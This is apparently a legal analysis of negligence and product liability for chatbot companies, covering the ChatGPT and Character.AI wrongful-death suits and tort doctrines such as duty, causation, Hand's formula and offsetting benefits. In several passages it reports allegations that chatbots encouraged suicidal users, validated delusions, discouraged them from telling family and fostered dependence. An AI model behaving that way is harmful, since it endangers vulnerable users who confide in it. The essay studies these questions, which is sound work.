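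The court held that counselors who are not therapists have no such duty. The pastors lacked the professional training that doctors and hospitals have, and had no control over a patient's surroundings. The court also worried that liability would discourage informal counseling and leave some people in need with nobody to talk to. Miers and Yeh make much the same argument about chatbots. Two justices would have recognized a limited duty because the church had presented itself as able to handle serious emotional problems. They still agreed that the parents should lose, since Nally was already seeing doctors.

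*Nally* is probably the most useful California precedent for a chatbot company. If a pastor who knows that a man still wants to die has no duty to prevent his suicide, OpenAI can argue that the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has none either. But *Nally* was about a failure to refer someone to professional help. The Raines' allegations are closer to a case in which a pastor urged Nally to hide his plans from his family, which would have raised a different question.

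The family of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, claims that OpenAI was effectively practicing psychotherapy without a license by designing ChatGPT to show clinical empathy (McGuireWoods, 2025). The families can use this claim to rebut the argument that a chatbot is nothing like a therapist. Shamblin's family makes it under a consumer-protection law, so winning would not automatically give OpenAI a therapist's duties. But it would make it harder for OpenAI to rely on a case about pastors, since California exempts pastors from the licensing rules for therapists.

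A special relationship can exist without a professional license. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that universities have one with their students during classroom activities, in a case brought after a student was stabbed by a classmate in a chemistry laboratory. The court considered whether one side depends on the other for safety, whether the other controls the means of protection, whether the relationship has clear boundaries and whether the stronger side benefits from it. A lonely boy who confides in ChatGPT every night may depend on it heavily, and only OpenAI can change how it answers him. But OpenAI has 1.2 billion users, a far larger and less clearly bounded group than a class of students. A court could more easily find a special relationship with users whom the company knows to be in danger than with everyone who has an account.

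Legislators can also create a duty that judges would not. Since January 2026, California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has required companies to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users to crisis services. It also lets injured users sue. Whether ChatGPT is a "companion chatbot" under the law is debatable, and most of the deaths in current lawsuits happened before it took effect.

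### Starting to help

Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. If a bystander shouts that he is fetching a rope for a drowning swimmer and everyone else stops looking for one, he can't just walk home. Under a rule that California courts take from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a person who takes on the task of protecting someone must do it with reasonable care. He is liable for carelessness if it increases the danger or if the other person is harmed because she relied on him.

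Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a separate claim of this kind, negligent undertaking. The theory has some appeal because OpenAI does monitor conversations for signs of suicide, and its software reportedly flagged hundreds of Adam Raine's messages. But Adam's parents would have to show that the monitoring left him worse off than no monitoring would have. He can't have relied on it if he didn't know about it, and his parents didn't know, so it can't have made them less watchful.

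The theory fits newer safety features better. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began offering in May 2026. An adult user can name a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers find that the user may have discussed self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern. Suppose a woman names her sister, and the sister stops calling every evening because she expects an alert. If OpenAI's reviewers carelessly ignore a clear warning, the sister's reliance on the feature has made the woman less safe. But OpenAI says only that it may notify the contact, and a court would probably hold it to no more than it offered.

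This rule could discourage companies from offering safeguards, because a company that never promises to watch over users can't break that promise. Courts limit this problem by restricting the duty to what the defendant undertook to do. For example, a company that offers to show users a crisis number hasn't agreed to call their parents.

### When a suicide breaks the chain of causation

A company that breached a duty of care can still win in court if the breach did not legally cause the death. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the chain of causation from an earlier wrong. If a careless driver injured a man who killed himself in despair a year later, the driver had to pay for the injury but not for the death.

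California has long recognized exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a widow alleged that the defendants had driven her husband to suicide with deliberate threats and insults. The appeals court held that people who intend to cause serious distress may be liable for a resulting suicide, even if they never wanted the person to die. Someone who was merely negligent is not liable if the person understood the act and could have chosen otherwise, but may be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide.

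This test fits some chatbot cases better than others. A man convinced by months of chatbot conversations that assassins are coming may well have lost control of his actions. Adam Raine's parents describe a boy who thought about suicide for months, and OpenAI could argue that he still had a choice. It is hard to tell whether someone has lost control, and few psychiatrists would claim they could do so from a transcript.

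Another exception, which may matter more, applies when the risk of suicide is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unattended can't escape liability by pointing to the suicide, because the purpose of watching the patient was to prevent it. Similarly, if a chatbot's replies are unsafe because they might encourage a suicidal boy, his suicide is the result that a careful company would have tried to avoid. The dispute about causation therefore depends partly on the dispute about duty.

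The family must also prove that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the death. This usually means showing that, more likely than not, the death would not have happened otherwise. An earlier illness doesn't defeat the claim by itself, because courts have long held that a defendant takes his victim as he finds him. Someone who carelessly knocks over a man with brittle bones has to pay for the broken hip. OpenAI's evidence that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT helps the company only if that history suggests he would have died anyway.

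OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit also blames the way their son used its product. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company's claim that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused the harm at least in part. In California, a plaintiff's share of the fault usually reduces the damages without eliminating them, so this argument could reduce what OpenAI has to pay if it loses. "Unforeseeable" is the strongest of these terms and the hardest to defend if OpenAI's own software was flagging his messages.

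Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop or use an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### Harmful design or failure to prevent?

The duty analysis so far depends on how the judge describes the case. Families say a company designed a product that made a vulnerable person worse. If the judge sees it that way, the company owes ordinary care unless a court finds a reason to excuse it. Companies say the person was already in danger and their product failed to prevent a suicide. On that view, the family has to show a special relationship or an undertaking, which *Nally* makes difficult.

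In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station popular with teenagers had offered money to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off a freeway and killed its driver. When the driver's family sued, the station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners. The California Supreme Court replied that the station's own contest had created the danger, so the family was not asking the station to rescue anybody.

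Companies would rather cite *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which the parents of a 19-year-old blamed his suicide on the music of Ozzy Osbourne. The appeals court found no duty and held that the First Amendment protected the songs. But it noted that Osbourne had not been interacting with any particular listener or urging him on. ChatGPT answers one person who has described how he feels. In this respect it is more like the disc jockey, who was telling listeners where to find him as they drove.

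Almost any failure in a product can sound like a failure to act. A car without brakes "fails to stop", yet nobody would say that the driver wanted a rescue from the manufacturer. Building the car without brakes was part of how the manufacturer made something dangerous. The more useful test is whether the product increased the danger the person was in. By that test, the allegations against chatbot companies fall on both sides of the line:

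| Allegation | Closer to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or confirmed a delusion | Harmful conduct | Its reply made the danger worse |
| It discouraged the user from telling family | Harmful conduct | It blocked help that might have come |
| The company designed it to encourage dependence | Harmful conduct | The design may have replaced human contact |
| Safeguards weakened in long conversations | Disputed | The flaw matters most if the later replies did harm |
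| The chatbot missed a hint about suicide | Failure to rescue | The user may have been no worse off than before |
| Software flagged the danger and nobody told the family | Failure to rescue | The danger existed without the software |

The families' lawyers have mostly, but not always, chosen their words accordingly. San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought twelve lawsuits together, and in their petition for it the lawyers stress design. Like the Raines, they blame ChatGPT's memory and imitation of empathy for fostering dependence. But they also complain that ChatGPT often fails to detect acute distress, "leaving users unsupported in critical moments". OpenAI could quote that line to support its own description, since leaving someone unsupported is what a bystander does.

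According to McGuireWoods, the Shamblin family argues in its negligence claim that OpenAI gathered a great deal of information about Zane's suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to give him validation and guidance that increased the risk. The claim concerns what OpenAI did with that information. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes a message ChatGPT sent him on the morning he died, telling him to "rest easy" and that he "did good". If the transcript is accurate, calling that reply a failure to prevent his death understates what ChatGPT did.

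Four of the families go further and allege that OpenAI violated California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Shamblins also allege manslaughter. In a California negligence case, violating a safety law can create a presumption that the defendant was careless. But it is difficult to show that OpenAI acted deliberately, because a program can produce encouraging words without anyone at the company having decided to encourage a suicide. The court in *McCollum* read the same law as requiring a specific intent to bring about a suicide.

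### The ruling against Character.AI

The first important ruling on a chatbot company's duty came in a Florida lawsuit. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had become intensely attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional personalities. In his last exchange with the character, he asked what would happen if he could come home right now, and it replied, "please do my sweet king". He died by suicide moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

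Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the complaint did not allege any legal duty that a court could recognize (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). Federal judge Anne Conway rejected that argument in May 2025. Rinkerman reports in his earlier article that she found the defendants owed a duty sufficient to support a negligence claim. Florida courts generally recognize a duty when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others, which makes a duty easier to establish than it might sound.

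Conway also described the case as one about design. Character.AI argued that it provided a service and that product-liability law does not cover ideas and words. She agreed that courts don't usually treat ideas as products, but reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations had been possible only because of alleged defects in the app. She therefore allowed the claims to go ahead insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction will be hard to apply to a chatbot, since its design consists largely of choices about what it will say.

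The judge was not persuaded at that stage that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025) quotes her as saying that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the technology behind the chatbot) are speech. She did dismiss one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

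No jury heard the case. Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and in January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms. A Colorado family's lawsuit against Character.AI was also heading for a settlement. Conway had assumed the allegations to be true, as judges must at that stage, so her ruling doesn't establish that Character.AI was careless or that it caused Sewell's death. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in California, but judges there may still consult it because few other courts have addressed a chatbot maker's duty.

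### The coordinated cases in California

The lawsuits against OpenAI have moved more slowly. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to put twelve of them, including the Raines', before one judge. OpenAI supported the plan and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases until that judge was appointed and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. A company would normally use such a challenge to argue that it owed no duty, so the order postponed that question.

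Lawyers told the court in July that about two dozen lawsuits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group expects its new cases to join the others.

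No judge in the coordinated cases appears to have ruled on duty by early December 2026. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted earlier that year that the court in the Raine case had not resolved duty, defect or causation. The families' lawyers wrote in their petition that there was "a paucity of appellate authority". An appeals court will probably have to decide whether *Nally* covers chatbots, and that could take years.

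OpenAI may also cite a recent decision about drugs. Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities* reports that the California Supreme Court held, in the Gilead Tenofovir Cases, that drugmakers have no duty to bring allegedly safer alternatives to market more quickly. An AI company could argue the same about a safer model it was still developing. But the patients in that case based their negligence claim on the delay and did not try to show that the drug they took was defective, whereas the families suing OpenAI say the version their relatives used was itself dangerous.

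### A federal order that did not decide the merits

An April 2026 order has received more attention than its content deserves. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT. His mother's estate sued in state court, in one of the coordinated cases, and his own estate in federal court. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that people close to him were spying on him and wanted him dead.

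OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case because it overlapped with the first. He refused because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not consider whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a duty. Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, accurately lists the order under the heading "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but a reader could easily mistake that for a finding that the claims were legally sound.

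Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes Seeborg's observation in the order that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. He added that OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other. A company could therefore have a duty to warn about self-harm but not violence, or the reverse.

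### The Florida State University case

In a case about violence, OpenAI has argued openly that it had no duty. In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University. A year later Vandana Joshi, who represents the estate of Tiru Chabba, one of the people killed, sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court. According to Rinkerman, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman's delusions and gave him information he used to plan the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI should have had a way to alert a human who could call the police.

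Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on what seems to be the same lawsuit. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him. Its position is strong if the court focuses on the allegation about calling the police, because OpenAI is not the gunman's therapist and *Tarasoff* is not Florida law. But the absence of a duty to warn is irrelevant if the court treats the complaint as being about what ChatGPT told him, including the allegation that it encouraged delusions.

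A win for OpenAI there would not settle the suicide cases. Chabba never used ChatGPT, whereas Adam Raine was a user writing to it about himself. It is easier to argue that a company owes a duty of care to its user than to a stranger on a campus. Rinkerman notes that Joshi also alleges negligent entrustment, a claim against someone who hands a dangerous object to a person unfit to use it. The complaint bases this claim on OpenAI's power to suspend the gunman's account.

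A California judge, Harold Kahn, has already ordered OpenAI to keep a user's account suspended to protect another person, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man's former girlfriend told the court in April that ChatGPT had fueled his delusions about her and that he would use it to plan threats. The suspension was to last until a further hearing in May. Such an emergency order is meant to prevent harm while a case is pending, and it doesn't decide whether OpenAI would owe the woman damages.

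### The state lawsuits

State attorneys general can avoid much of the argument about duty. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the October lawsuits mainly allege deception. The states say OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

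A state that sues over deception has to show that what the company told people was misleading. It doesn't normally have to show that the company owed a duty of care to any particular user, or that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The complaints describe suicides, violence and delusions mostly as evidence that the company's assurances were false. Florida's lawsuit is somewhat broader, because its Attorney General claims authority to enforce common-law rights as well as the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

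A state's deception suit doesn't settle whether a chatbot maker owes users a duty of care, because the state can win penalties and force the company to change its claims or its product without establishing that the company owes anything to an injured person. Helping most people is also no defense to a charge of deception, just as a drug's usefulness doesn't entitle its maker to hide a side effect.

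### What OpenAI pleads

No California court has ruled on this duty, so OpenAI's choice of arguments suggests what its lawyers think will work. Its answer to the Raines' lawsuit is mainly about Adam. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) summarizes what the company told the court about his chats and his earlier suicidal thoughts. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230 among the company's defenses. Section 230 is the federal law that stops courts from treating websites as the publishers of what other people post. It is doubtful that the law covers a chatbot's replies, because the chatbot writes them itself.

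The net-benefit defense does not appear in any of these accounts. They don't list every defense in the filing, so OpenAI could have pleaded something like it, but it was clearly not the defense the company wanted the public to notice. OpenAI doesn't use it in its statement about the lawsuit either, where it promises to present the facts with care and to keep improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. The company has come closest to this defense outside the litigation, when Altman publicly told Tucker Carlson how gratifying it was to hear about lives that ChatGPT had saved.

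The negligence claim fails if OpenAI owed Adam no duty, whether or not ChatGPT has helped anyone. If OpenAI did owe him a duty, the help ChatGPT gave other people does not show that its replies to him were careful. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, which is more useful evidence because it concerns how ChatGPT treated him. But citing those referrals is risky for OpenAI, because by doing so the company concedes that it had taken on the job of responding to suicidal users. A jury may then consider how well it did that job when ChatGPT did not direct him to help.

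## Where does overall benefit count in a negligence or product-liability case?

Suppose a judge rules that the company owed Dana a duty of care, and her case goes to a jury. The company asks to call some of the 5,000 people its chatbot helped as witnesses. Dana's lawyer would object that their stories have nothing to do with what the chatbot told her, and would be right on most of the issues. But other people's interests do count at several points in a lawsuit.

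### Learned Hand's barge

The jury first has to decide whether the company breached its duty. American lawyers often explain breach with a formula from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the man employed to look after it, had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

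The barge's owner sought payment for the sinking from the companies responsible for the tug that had worked on the moorings. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless too. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, reduced the problem to three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the loss the accident would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L.

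Hand did not put numbers into his formula. He reasoned that a barge is more likely to break loose in a storm or a crowded harbor, but that a bargee has to go ashore sometimes. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

American courts rarely mention the formula, and most states' standard jury instructions leave it out, according to research cited by the law professor Ariel Porat in *Misalignments in Tort Law* (2011). Porat thinks courts often make the same rough comparison anyway. Feldman and Kim write in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the one economists now name after him. The formula is still useful here because it shows where a benefit to other people would enter the calculation.

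### A safeguard that also costs lives

Imagine software that ends a conversation and displays a crisis number whenever it detects a suicide plan. It would cost $5 million a year and prevent two deaths. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, a round figure somewhat below those US agencies use, P times L is $20 million.

The software also raises false alarms. It cuts off people who are describing an old despair or looking for a reason to get through the night, and some of them might die because the conversation stopped. Those deaths are part of the safeguard's burden:

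| Deaths from false alarms | Burden of the safeguard (B) | Loss it prevents (P × L) | Is leaving it out negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 1 | $15 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 2 | $25 million | $20 million | No |

Suppose the chatbot also saves 400 other people a year, with or without the safeguard. None of the figures in the table changes. Those 400 people survive either way, so they are no reason to leave the safeguard out. The company can count only the benefits that would be lost by adding the safeguard.

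Courts do take this kind of benefit seriously. *Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014) describes a 1940 New Hampshire case, *Cooley v. Public Service Co.*, in which a loud noise on a telephone line injured a customer. The court found no negligence because the noise resulted from precautions that protected bystanders from electrocution. The bystanders' safety was a good reason not to change the equipment, even though they were strangers to the customer.

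Dana's company has no such reason, because the only burden of adopting the safer version was that people would have spent less time talking to the chatbot. A company may count lost revenue as a cost, but few jurors would think it outweighed a serious risk to users' health.

The chatbot's total benefit becomes relevant if Dana's lawyer argues that the company should never have released it. The burden of that precaution includes losing all the good the chatbot does. The net-benefit defense is strongest against this claim, so a sensible lawyer will instead propose a narrower precaution, such as the safer reply. If she argues that the company should have kept the chatbot away from people with signs of psychosis, the company can point only to the good the chatbot does for those people.

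Some people will object that the formula treats all the deaths in the table alike. If Foot was right that injuring someone is worse than failing to help, a death that the chatbot encouraged should weigh more than one that happened after it abruptly ended the conversation. Jurors who agree can give it more weight, because judges normally tell them to consider what a reasonable person would do rather than giving them an equation.

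### When the design itself is on trial

Dana could also sue over the chatbot's design without proving that anyone was careless, if the court accepts that a chatbot is a product. California's rules for such claims come from a lawsuit over a 1970 accident at a Santa Cruz building site. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift, when its load of lumber seemed to tip. His coworkers shouted at him to jump, and when he did, a falling piece of lumber badly injured him.

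Barker argued that the loader should have had stabilizing arms, a roll bar and a seat belt. The manufacturer's experts replied that a seat belt would have made the loader more dangerous, because an operator might need to get out fast. The jury sided with the manufacturer, but the California Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had defined a design defect too narrowly. *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (Tobriner, 1978) set out two ways to prove a design defect.

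A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The product's benefits don't count in this test. In 1994 the court limited the test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and a judge might decide that chatbots are too complicated. But most people could probably say without expert help whether they expect a homework helper to talk a boy out of letting his family see his distress.

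The other route is the risk-utility test, which California courts call the risk-benefit test. Jurors weigh the design's benefits against its dangers. Tobriner writes that they may consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users. Jurors may also use hindsight, so a design can be defective even if a careful company would have chosen it at the time.

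Other users' interests count mainly when the safer design would have disadvantages for them. Tobriner gives the example of a passenger injured when a car's fuel tank exploded in a crash. The manufacturer could have put the tank somewhere else, but the jury also needed to know whether that would have caused more injuries in more common accidents. A chatbot company can make the same argument against a version that ends every conversation about suicide, but the argument is harder to make against one that keeps talking and encourages users to confide in someone.

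The test also helps plaintiffs by shifting part of the burden of proof to the company. In a negligence case, Dana must show that the company was careless. Under *Barker*, she must show that the design caused her injury, and then the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Tobriner reasoned that the relevant technical facts are "peculiarly within the knowledge of the manufacturer". Nobody has good figures for the lives that chatbots save, and under this rule the lack of evidence would count against the company.

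Overall benefit is most likely to count when nobody can suggest a safer design. Jurors applying *Barker* would then weigh the product's whole usefulness against its dangers, because they would have no alternative to compare it with. In many states, though, the company might not need to argue overall benefit, because a plaintiff who can't propose a reasonable alternative design usually loses. Courts in some states use a list of factors by the law professor John Wade, which begins with the product's usefulness to its user and to the public. The list also includes the maker's ability to remove the danger without spoiling the product, so it doesn't help a company that had a safer design available.

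### Warning users of the danger

Even a well-designed product may need a warning. Justice Joshua Groban (2026) explains in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* that a plaintiff in California must show that the manufacturer knew or had reason to know of the danger, had no reason to think users would recognize it, and did not take reasonable care to warn them. A company can hardly defend a failure to warn by pointing to satisfied users, because a warning would have left the product just as useful to them.

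The company could argue that a warning would have frightened some users away from something that helps, as critics say the FDA's antidepressant warning did. That is a fair reason to word a warning carefully or to leave out a remote or doubtful danger, but not a good reason to hide a serious danger the company knows about. People can't decide whether the benefits justify the risk if they have heard only about the benefits.

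A warning that chatbots sometimes confirm false beliefs would probably have done little for Dana. By her fourth night without sleep, she would have had to believe it over a chatbot that agreed with her. The safer reply would have protected her whether or not she read the warning.

### Why drugs get special treatment

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) imposes strict liability for defective products in section 402A. Comment k makes an exception for valuable products that cannot be made safe, which it calls "unavoidably unsafe". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause terrible injuries. Untreated rabies is almost always fatal, so the comment treats selling the vaccine as plainly justified. A maker who prepares such a product properly and gives adequate warnings is not strictly liable for the harm it does.

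California extended this protection to every prescription drug in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988). The case was about DES, a hormone that doctors had given to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that was blamed for injuring their children. Plaintiffs can't use the *Barker* tests against a prescription drug's design, so they have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, gave inadequate warnings or made a faulty batch. Groban quotes the court's fear in *Brown* that strict liability would make companies "reluctant to undertake research programs" and that the cost of insurance would make medicines too expensive for people who need them.

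A later restatement, published in 1998, goes further. It says a drug's design is not defective if reasonable doctors who knew the risks and benefits would prescribe it to at least one class of patients. If a drug were excellent for older adults but dangerous for teenagers, a teenager it injured could not win by attacking the design, because the drug is good for other patients. Few courts have adopted this rule, but it comes closer than any other in product law to the net-benefit defense.

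The rule is tolerable for drugs because a doctor decides which patients get them. If the warnings are good, she can give the drug to the older adult and keep it from the teenager. General-purpose chatbots have neither a prescriber nor a regulator's approval. A therapeutic chatbot that the FDA had approved and doctors prescribed would have a much better claim to similar protection.

### The safer drug that Gilead held back

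Gilead Sciences has sold an HIV drug called TDF, which can damage the kidneys and bones, since 2001. Soon after TDF's approval, Gilead compared it with a related drug, TAF, in a 14-day trial in which 20 people took TAF and ten took TDF. Thousands of patients later sued, saying the trial had confirmed earlier signs that TAF was just as effective and considerably less toxic. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004, started again in 2010 and got it approved in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF was due to expire. The patients allege that Gilead held TAF back to make as much money as possible from both drugs. Gilead says the trial did not show a meaningful improvement.

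The patients conceded that TDF was not defective and claimed only that the delay was negligent. An intermediate court let the claim proceed, but in August 2026 the California Supreme Court rejected it six to one, according to Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don't have 'duty to innovate', California court rules*.

Groban, writing for the majority, doubted that a manufacturer can be negligent over a product that isn't defective, but did not decide the question. He held that even if a manufacturer can be, drugmakers should be exempt from that liability when choosing whether to develop a possibly safer alternative. One reason was how little Gilead could have known. Two weeks of data on 20 people can't show that a drug is safer over years of use, and fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win approval. Even after approval, some doctors and patients would have preferred TDF.

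He also considered the effect on other patients. If companies had a duty to pursue every promising alternative, they might spend their research money on small improvements to existing drugs and neglect diseases that have no treatment. They might avoid testing a backup drug in case the results later helped someone sue them, or keep a lifesaving drug off the market until they had tested all the alternatives. Gilead estimated that finishing TAF would cost about $100 million.

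So the interests of people outside the lawsuit, whom a new legal duty might harm in the future, helped decide the case before any jury could hear it. Groban mentions that drugs like TDF are a mainstay of HIV treatment, which saves millions of lives a year, but he does not give that as a reason for excusing Gilead. If TDF had been defective, the lives it saved would not have protected the company from a claim of negligent design.

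Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero would have decided the case on a simpler ground, that a plaintiff who doesn't allege a defect has no claim against a manufacturer. The dissenting judge, Kelli Evans, accused the majority of giving drug companies "sweeping immunity". She emphasized the allegation that Gilead had delayed TAF for profit, but Groban replied that a court deciding whether a duty exists must consider drugmakers in general rather than one company's motives.

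It isn't clear how far the decision extends beyond drugs. Groban worried that the patients' theory would let people sue a carmaker for not adding automatic braking sooner, but he didn't decide how the law should treat other industries. A chatbot company can release a new version without years of trials or a regulator's permission, so it has less excuse for waiting. But if its only evidence was a promising result from a few dozen simulated conversations, it could fairly say that it didn't yet know whether the new version was safer. Dana's company knew that its new version was safer, and she could argue that the old one was defective for that reason.

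### What comes off the damages

If Dana wins, the jury has to put a price on her lost wages, hospital bills and suffering. The company might ask for a discount because of the good it did. Section 920 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* allows one only if the same wrongful conduct that harmed the plaintiff also benefited her, and the benefit has to be to the same interest that the conduct harmed. Even then, a court subtracts it only as far as that is fair. These examples, all from Porat and Posner, show how the rule usually works:

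| What the defendant did | Harm to the plaintiff | Benefit | Subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operated on her ear without consent | Pain from the operation | Less pain later | Yes |
| Spread a false story about a surgeon | Lost income | Fees from lectures to curious crowds | Yes |
| Flooded his land | Damage to the land | Profit from selling the ice | No |
| Hit her with a car on her way to the airport | Injured leg | Missed a plane that crashed | No |
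| Hit a pedestrian while rushing a passenger to the hospital | The pedestrian's injuries | The passenger's life | No |

The rule sometimes matters in drug cases. In a 2013 case in a Florida federal court, a woman said a drug she had taken to prevent bone fractures had damaged her jaw. The court allowed the manufacturer a reduction in damages for the good the drug had done her. In Dana's case, the company might argue for a similar reduction if its chatbot had calmed her panic attacks for months before her breakdown. That could conceivably reduce her damages for mental suffering, but not for lost wages, which are a different interest. She would answer that the comforting replies were not the wrongful ones, and that the safer version of the chatbot would have calmed her too.

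Benefits to anyone else are irrelevant at this stage. Porat and Posner doubt that a court would reduce damages for a drug's harmful side effects because the drug had unexpectedly helped other patients. They also describe a prisoner who murdered another inmate and had to pay for the funeral. He argued that the government had saved far more than that on his victim's food and shelter, but the court made him pay in full.

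The same limit protects the company, because Dana can recover only for her own injuries, not for those of the other 49 people the chatbot left worse off, even if none of them sues.

The good the company does can matter a little more when a jury considers punitive damages. In California a plaintiff can get them by proving malice, oppression or fraud, and a conscious disregard for people's safety can count as malice. Evidence that a company worked hard to help distressed users might persuade a jury that it was not indifferent to them. But jurors can react very badly to a company that weighs risks to people against money. In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who had been badly burned in a Ford Pinto, after hearing that the company had put off cheap improvements to the fuel system to save money. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million, and an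 appeals court upheld the reduced amount. Jurors would probably react similarly to a memo showing that Dana's company kept the old chatbot to get longer sessions.

### Paying for the dock

A real case resembles that of Feinberg's backpacker, who owed the cabin's owner for the furniture he burned. In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* had just finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm began. Leaving would have been reckless, so the crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore out. The waves repeatedly drove the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage.

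In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted sensibly but still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. The crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense, and the court did not think the dock's owner should bear the cost of saving someone else's property. If net benefit alone determined liability, the shipowner would have owed nothing, because the ship was worth far more than the damage.

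In *Harm–Benefit Interactions*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2014) defend liability in cases of this kind. They analyze situations in which someone harms a victim but also benefits himself, and conclude that the case for making the injurer pay is stronger when the benefit exceeds the harm. It can therefore be more important to hold an injurer liable when he was not negligent than when he was.

Dana probably couldn't rely on *Vincent*, though its rule would appeal to someone in her position. The court said that the dock's owner would have had no claim if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock, and a chatbot that unexpectedly harms a user is more like that disabled ship. *Vincent* fits better when a company knows that its design will injure some users and keeps it because it is good for business, but courts have mostly confined the case to people who knowingly use someone else's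 property in an emergency. If the company had taken reasonable care and its chatbot had no defect, Dana would very likely get nothing, even though the company profited from the product that hurt her.

### The case for subtracting more

Porat's article *Offsetting Risks* (2007) argues that courts treat benefits to other people inconsistently. Courts consider both the risks that someone's conduct increased and the risks it reduced when they decide whether that person was negligent, but they ignore the reduced risks when they set damages. The article, which focuses on doctors, argues that this makes defendants pay too much.

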